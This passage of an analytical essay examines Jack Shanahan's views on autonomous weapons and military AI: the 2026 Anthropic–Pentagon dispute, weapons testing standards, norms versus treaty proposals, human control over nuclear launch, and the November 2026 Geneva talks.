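In February 2026 Shanahan applied his rule to a particular technology. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to bar the use of its chatbot Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before.

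Shanahan posted his response on LinkedIn that day, and Business Insider printed much of it in *Here's what smart people are saying about Anthropic's public spat* (2026). He wrote that no LLM, "anywhere, in its current form", should be considered for a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and that it was "ludicrous even to suggest it". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude.) He thought both of Anthropic's red lines were reasonable, and said that over-reliance on the most advanced models in national security was, at this stage, "a recipe for catastrophe". He also thought the two sides should have settled the matter quietly, and wanted government, industry and academia to work together on new rules for all such models.

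Shanahan ran Project Maven when Google's employees rebelled against it. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* that Shanahan acknowledged people might expect him to side with the Pentagon, but said he had more sympathy for Anthropic than he'd had for Google in 2018.

Shanahan added that "at least in theory" the directive wouldn't allow such a weapon without sufficient human oversight. He was right to hedge, because the directive doesn't mention language models or require a person to oversee each attack. It does require testing that gives sufficient confidence in a weapon, and technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. A language model that sometimes invents facts, for reasons its developers can't fully trace, ought to fail those requirements if testers and officials apply them strictly.

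The Pentagon addressed its public answer to Anthropic, not Shanahan. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military did not want to use AI to develop weapons "that operate without human involvement", and that it would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. O'Brien notes that neither Parnell nor other officials explained how they did want to use the technology. "Human involvement" is as vague as "in the loop", since it could mean only that a person launches the weapon.

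SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes a fuller argument that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made on a podcast in March. Michael said the military was developing procedures to allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. He said that if a Chinese hypersonic missile left only 90 seconds to respond, an autonomous counterattack in space would be low-risk because there would be little else to hit. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

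Shanahan might well accept both examples, since he also wants the human role to vary with the mission. But neither shows that a language model is the right software. The Phalanx gun has long fired at incoming missiles automatically without a language model. Michael made a better point about contracts. Anthropic had offered him exceptions for particular scenarios, and he replied that he couldn't predict every use the military might find for AI over the next 20 years. It is a real problem for a general to need a supplier's permission for each new use.

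In June Shanahan doubted that the military's own testing could be trusted to keep unready models out of weapons. If it could, his rule would not need the supplier's permission. He told the panel that the companies had recommended independent evaluation of their models, and that he was "not convinced that is happening" before the military used them in combat, "really for the first time". That would break his rule against first use in combat. He was more worried about a model that ranks targets or suggests courses of action than about one that helps someone write an order.

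The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the researcher Missy Cummings would go further than Shanahan. She wants government agencies to prohibit generative AI from controlling or guiding any weapon, because language models make too many mistakes. Shanahan's objection covers only fully autonomous lethal weapons, and his words "in its current form" suggest that he could change his mind. Anthropic also said that the leading systems at the time were not reliable enough for such weapons. Companies have released newer models since February, but by Shanahan's reasoning, a better model would still have to pass tests inside the weapon, against an enemy trying to fool it.

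The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, cutting it off from defence work, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Late in March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the military was still using Claude extensively in the Iran war and that Defense Secretary Hegseth still insisted on "all lawful uses". OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Semafor reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal prohibited autonomous weapons, but also that the Pentagon already reflected this principle in law and policy. If the contract only repeats existing policy, it adds little protection, because the directive permits autonomous weapons.

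In his June memorandum, Trump then told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, according to Nguyen and Horowitz. Companies now have a strong reason not to insist on red lines like Anthropic's, so limiting autonomy depends more on the Pentagon's own testing and review.

### How good a machine has to be

Any weapon will make some mistakes in testing. On the June panel, an audience member asked how to compare a weapon's errors with those people make. Shanahan said he had often thought about this while running Maven and the JAIC. He said people tended to assume that humans made few mistakes and that machines should make none, and he had sometimes felt that his own organizations held machines to a higher standard. He said that only data, not instinct, could settle what the standard should be.

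He also said that any review after a war must compare people working alone, machines working alone, and the two working together. The combination needs its own test because its error rate can't be predicted from the other two. Suppose an analyst working alone wrongly marks 40 of 1,000 buildings as military, and the software wrongly marks 50. If the analyst then reviews the software's list and catches 40 of its errors, 10 remain. If the analyst has come to trust the software and catches only 5, 45 remain, more than the analyst made alone. Shanahan believes people and machines can improve each other's performance, but he called the matter "a little bit of an open book" and wanted more evidence.

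There is a case for holding machines to a higher standard than people even when their average error rate is the same. Analysts make different mistakes on different days, but all copies of the same software can make the same mistake at once, and an enemy who discovers it can exploit every copy. On the panel, Feldstein instead attributed the double standard to people's discomfort with letting a machine take full control. He gave the example of self-driving cars, which he said were probably far safer than human drivers overall.

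The data Shanahan wants would have to come partly from investigations of real strikes. Amy McAuliffe, a former CIA official on the panel, said the best practice is to have the damage assessed by a different unit from the one that carried out the strike. That only helps if commanders order the reviews, and after the Minab school strike they held off on the usual review of the intelligence.

### Speed and the people who do the testing

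In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo meant to speed up adoption and make the military an "AI-first" force. Shanahan told the panel that he liked about 80 percent of it. He objected that it confused responsible AI with diversity programmes, which he said were unrelated, and that it favoured speed above all else. He was also angered by a line about using only models that provide "the objective truth", as he recalled it. "There is no such thing as objective truth with a frontier model," he said, and he thought the line showed that its writers misunderstood the technology.

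Testers can measure how often a model mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher, but they have no comparable test for whether it provides objective truth. Shanahan wanted senior officials who understood the technology's limits and would insist on testing and benchmarks. He cited Jane Pinelis, who had run testing for Maven and the JAIC, as an example. He was much less confident than he had been in 2019. He now heard the Pentagon saying "go fast, don't worry as much about the testing and evaluation piece of it", and he feared that other countries heard the same message.

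The proposed two-thirds cut to the operational test office, which the Arms Control Association reported, gives Shanahan's argument some support. Under the directive, that office sets standards for realistic testing, approves the test plans for major programmes and decides what data the military must collect after a weapon enters service. The cut is only a budget request, and the military services do much of the testing themselves. Still, it is hard to see how a much smaller office could take on the continuous testing he recommends.

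The amount of testing needed is also set to grow. The planning memo for the new Autonomous Warfare Command gives it the mission of rapidly building uncrewed systems at scale and adapting them, and every substantial adaptation needs retesting. The near-term milestones Vincent lists cover robotics careers, talks with Congress about the command's powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing. The Senate's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS, which would at least let some people outside the department see how much testing it does.

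## Why Shanahan prefers norms to a ban

An international rule could also limit autonomous weapons if the Pentagon's own testing is not enough. Shanahan was wary of formal agreements in 2019 and noticeably less so by 2026. He does not appear to have said publicly whether he opposes a preemptive ban, meaning a treaty that outlaws lethal autonomous weapons before armies use them widely. His scepticism about a ban is an inference, mostly from his remarks on arms control in the 2019 Georgetown talk.

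### The proposals

About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organizations have called for a preemptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The United States does not support one. The ban would not be entirely preemptive, because the Harpy and the Phalanx gun have been selecting their own targets for decades. A ban on every such weapon would take both out of service unless the treaty exempted them.

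Other proposals would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, has recommended this since 2021. It would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. It would allow others with limits on the type of target, the area, the length of the mission and the presence of civilians. In August the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain.

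Norms are public statements of how states ought to behave, with no legal force. The main American example is the State Department's political declaration on military AI and autonomy, issued in November 2023. A year later 58 states had endorsed it.

| Proposal | A Harpy that hunts radars | A drone that selects people as targets | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all lethal autonomous weapons | Forbidden, unless the text exempts it | Forbidden | Yes, on states that join |
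| Treaty of prohibitions and regulations | Allowed within limits | Forbidden in the ICRC's version | Yes, on states that join |
| Norms | Allowed | Allowed, subject to existing law | No |

Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* criticizes a "ban or bust" mentality that leaves out the treaty in the middle row. Shanahan doesn't seem to have addressed that option either.

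### The 2019 argument

At Georgetown, Shanahan said he disliked the term "arms control" for AI and did not use it, because AI is "largely a commercial technology". He thought most of the hype was uninformed and some of it "Hollywood-driven". He did not expect the killer-robot worst case "any time in my immediate future". He was more interested in international rules, norms and behaviour, "at least as a starting point".

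This was also the Pentagon's position. In his written testimony that March, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-502*, Shanahan promised multilateral cooperation and "new norms for responsible behavior". The Breaking Defense reporter added that norms do not bind the United States the way arms control does, an explanation Shanahan didn't give himself.

The commercial point is a good argument against trying to control AI as such. Inspectors can't count copies of an image-recognition model the way they count missiles, and a tractor company may use the same model to spot weeds. But campaigners want to prohibit a use of the technology, and states have done that before. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids turning the chemical industry's products into weapons without shutting down the industry. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army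 had used them widely, and the ban didn't cover surgical lasers. Human Rights Watch has cited it as a precedent for autonomous weapons.

Verification is a more serious problem. One drone might show its operator a picture and wait for a tap on the screen before firing, while an outwardly identical drone fires by itself. An inspector would see no difference between the aircraft, and an engineer could turn the first into the second with a software update after the inspection. The 1972 convention against biological weapons is a discouraging precedent, because it had no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years after joining.

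Supporters of a treaty can reply that the laser ban has no inspectors either and has mostly held. States could also require weapons to record how they selected each target, as the Senate's draft defence bill would. Such records would help investigators after a suspicious strike, but they would be much less useful for checking on a rival in advance. No government is likely to hand its targeting logs to an enemy during a war.

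Shanahan's argument from hype has weakened the most since 2019. If fully autonomous weapons were distant then, it was a good time to agree limits, since no army would have had to give up a weapon it relied on. By 2025 Shanahan himself was urging the Pentagon to speed up its plans for them. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet in large numbers.

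The case for a treaty doesn't depend on anything like the Terminator, either. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that these weapons would have difficulty distinguishing civilians from fighters and would miss subtle signs of a person's intent. It also argues that their opacity would make it hard to hold an operator or developer responsible.

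Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela, who both teach at West Point, answered objections of this kind in *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. They regard unreliability as an engineering problem and point out that the law already forbids weapons that behave unpredictably. They also deny that there is an accountability gap, because people decide to arm and deploy the machine, and their state is responsible for the result.

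The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of responsibility, that of states and that of individuals. A state can be responsible for a strike even if no court could convict any individual of it. Nasu and Korpela's example of a war crime is using a weapon while *knowing* that it can't reliably hit lawful targets. A commander who trusted a test report in good faith wouldn't meet that description.

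### Whether rivals would comply

Nasu and Korpela add an argument that Shanahan did not make in 2019. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and those investing most in autonomous weapons are the least likely to join. The law-abiding states that did join would lack a technology that could decide a war. They think civilians would also lose some protection, since a drone with good sensors could break off an attack when it detected civilians, and a more accurate weapon can carry a smaller warhead.

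Some evidence supports Shanahan's point about rivals. Volpi Hiebert (2026), in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in 2023 that many delegations prioritized human control but Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". China has expressed support on and off for some kind of ban, while its army's procurement requests show that it is prototyping AI that can identify and strike targets.

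But the same objection applies to norms, since a government that would break a treaty is unlikely to keep a promise with no legal force. Norms leave the United States free to stop following them as soon as Russia or China misbehaves, and critics want a treaty precisely to deny states that freedom. *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026), an October post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog, calls in its summary for rules on autonomous weapons.

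Support for norms has also weakened since Shanahan recommended them. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a blueprint at the 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not. The United States has therefore backed away from the kind of agreement Shanahan preferred.

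That leaves the directive, which the government can rewrite, as Trump's June memorandum showed. In March Human Rights Watch wrote that Hegseth's January AI memo had "apparently" removed the human-judgment requirement. This looks mistaken, or at least premature, because the directive's text had not changed and the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current policy on 26 March.

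Congress has made it harder to change the directive quietly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense secretary must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. The secretary must also report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and a recent law requires notice of any waiver. None of these requirements makes a change depend on Congress's consent.

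Governments can also leave treaties. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia. But they had to do it openly and wait six months, while a change to the directive can take effect at once.

### The nuclear exception

The one limit Shanahan accepts without conditions is that a person must make any decision to launch nuclear weapons. He told the Georgetown audience that nobody was keener than he was on AI in the Defense Department, but nuclear command and control was the only area where he paused. He had read an article proposing an American "dead hand", and his answer was "No. We do not." The name comes from a Soviet system designed to order a launch automatically if the leadership had been killed.

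In 2019 Shanahan gave "the immaturity of technology" as one reason for caution, but that reason could stop applying as the technology matures. The reasons Shanahan (2025) gave in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* won't become outdated so easily. He wrote that machines cannot replicate human moral judgment, common sense or understanding of context, and that the launch decision "must remain a distinctly human responsibility".

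The article begins with the November 2024 meeting in Lima at which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. Shanahan calls their nonbinding statement an important beginning, but he doubts that a formal agreement will follow soon and says it remains to be seen whether later administrations will act on it. Human control over nuclear decisions is the limit he cares about most, but the State Department's declaration on military AI, the main American statement of norms, omits it. He observes in an endnote that a draft had included it.

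Shanahan considers automated launch relatively easy to prohibit, and spends most of the article on AI that influences the person who decides. For example, image software could mistake a rocket test for preparations to attack, a language model could repeat the error in an intelligence summary, and an adviser could pass the summary to the president. A human would still make the final decision, but on false information and perhaps without knowing that AI was involved. The error would be hard to trace because the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into the wider nuclear command system.

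At a minimum, Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also warns about AI that could reliably find missile submarines or mobile launchers. A country that no longer trusted its weapons to survive a first strike would have more reason to fire first. If studies showed that the combined effects of AI were bad enough, he would consider "outright prohibitions" in this area.

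Shanahan doesn't explain why a fixed line is right for nuclear operations and a flexible standard is right for conventional weapons, but his rule that autonomy may go only as far as tests have shown it to be safe supplies much of the answer. He writes that nuclear operations demand absolute reliability, and that no current simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis. By the 3/*n* rule, even 3,000 simulated crises without an error would leave open an error rate of about 1 in 1,000. A commander might accept that rate for a radar-seeking missile, but nobody should accept it for a machine that could start a nuclear war. Since no test could show such a machine to be safe enough, Shanahan's rule amounts to a ban.

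Keeping a person in charge also has fewer drawbacks in the nuclear case. There may be only one decision, and Shanahan notes that even a warning of incoming missiles can leave minutes to make it, whereas a ship under attack may have seconds for each of many missiles. Nuclear powers also have good reason to want one another to keep people in charge, since any of them could be hit by another's mistake. This gives them the shared political interest that Nasu and Korpela say is necessary for weapons regulation to be feasible.

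However, two objections to a treaty on conventional weapons apply equally to nuclear launch. Much of the relevant AI is commercial, and inspectors could not easily confirm that another country's launch software requires a person's approval. Shanahan still supports requiring human control over nuclear launch, so neither objection can be enough to rule out limiting a particular use of AI.

The remaining objection is that a ban would put the military at a disadvantage, though how much depends on the weapon. A rule against machines that select people as targets would still allow the Phalanx and the Harpy. It might still put soldiers at a real disadvantage, for instance where jamming has cut every link to a drone's operator. That would be an argument against the rule, but Shanahan didn't make it in 2019.

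### Racing and the unofficial talks with China

At the June 2026 panel, Shanahan sounded much more worried about the absence of agreements. He takes part in "track two" dialogues, in which experts from rival countries meet without officially representing their governments. He discussed them in a podcast that CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026) announced in March.

He told the panel that his Chinese counterparts kept hearing how much AI the United States was using against Iran and now assumed it would use AI everywhere, including in nuclear operations. The Americans denied this, he said, "but the headlines are the headlines."

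This is one participant's account of private conversations, and the Chinese experts may have had their own reasons for stressing American behaviour. Still, it fits Shanahan's warning in the nuclear article that the mere perception of AI in nuclear command could be destabilizing. It also complicates his lifecycle paper of the same month, which cited Chinese and Russian plans as a reason for the Pentagon to move faster, because planners in Beijing can make the same argument about American plans.

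Shanahan calls these "racing dynamics". Suppose the United States and China would each prefer to test a new drone swarm for two years. If each expects the other to field its swarm after six months, both may cut their tests short and end up with less reliable weapons. Norms and conversation could help if fear is the only problem, because each side would wait if it believed the other would. They help much less if either side would gain by fielding first even while the other waited, because each then has a reason to cheat and an agreement needs a way to detect cheating. Shanahan was describing fear when he imagined other countries concluding "we have no choice", but countries surely also hope for an advantage.

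Amy McAuliffe, the former CIA official on the panel, had said that nobody really wanted to sign up to a prohibition, "which may make sense", but that serious discussions between the rival powers were important. Shanahan took up her point, saying the instability would only get worse unless states put something in place, whether nonproliferation, guardrails or international agreements. "They're going to be hard to get, but you need something," he said, according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript.

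Shanahan didn't choose between those options or endorse a ban. But nonproliferation is a standard form of arms control, a term he refused to use for AI in 2019. He also called norms only "a starting point" at the time, so he can ask for more now without contradicting himself.

### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's 128 parties can add a protocol on a particular kind of weapon, as they did with the laser ban, but they decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision.

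The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide what came next. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. On 18 November, during the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states in favor of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is more than three times the number that the Congressional Research Service gives for a preemptive ban, which suggests that many governments want binding rules but not a ban on every autonomous weapon.

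Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that on the last night, around two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still had states agreeing to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

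Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. But ABC News carried an Associated Press report of the same result. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker language.

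The outcome supports Shanahan's view that agreements are hard to get, though his own government contributed to the difficulty. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 by writing treaties outside the convention, where no single country could veto them. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.
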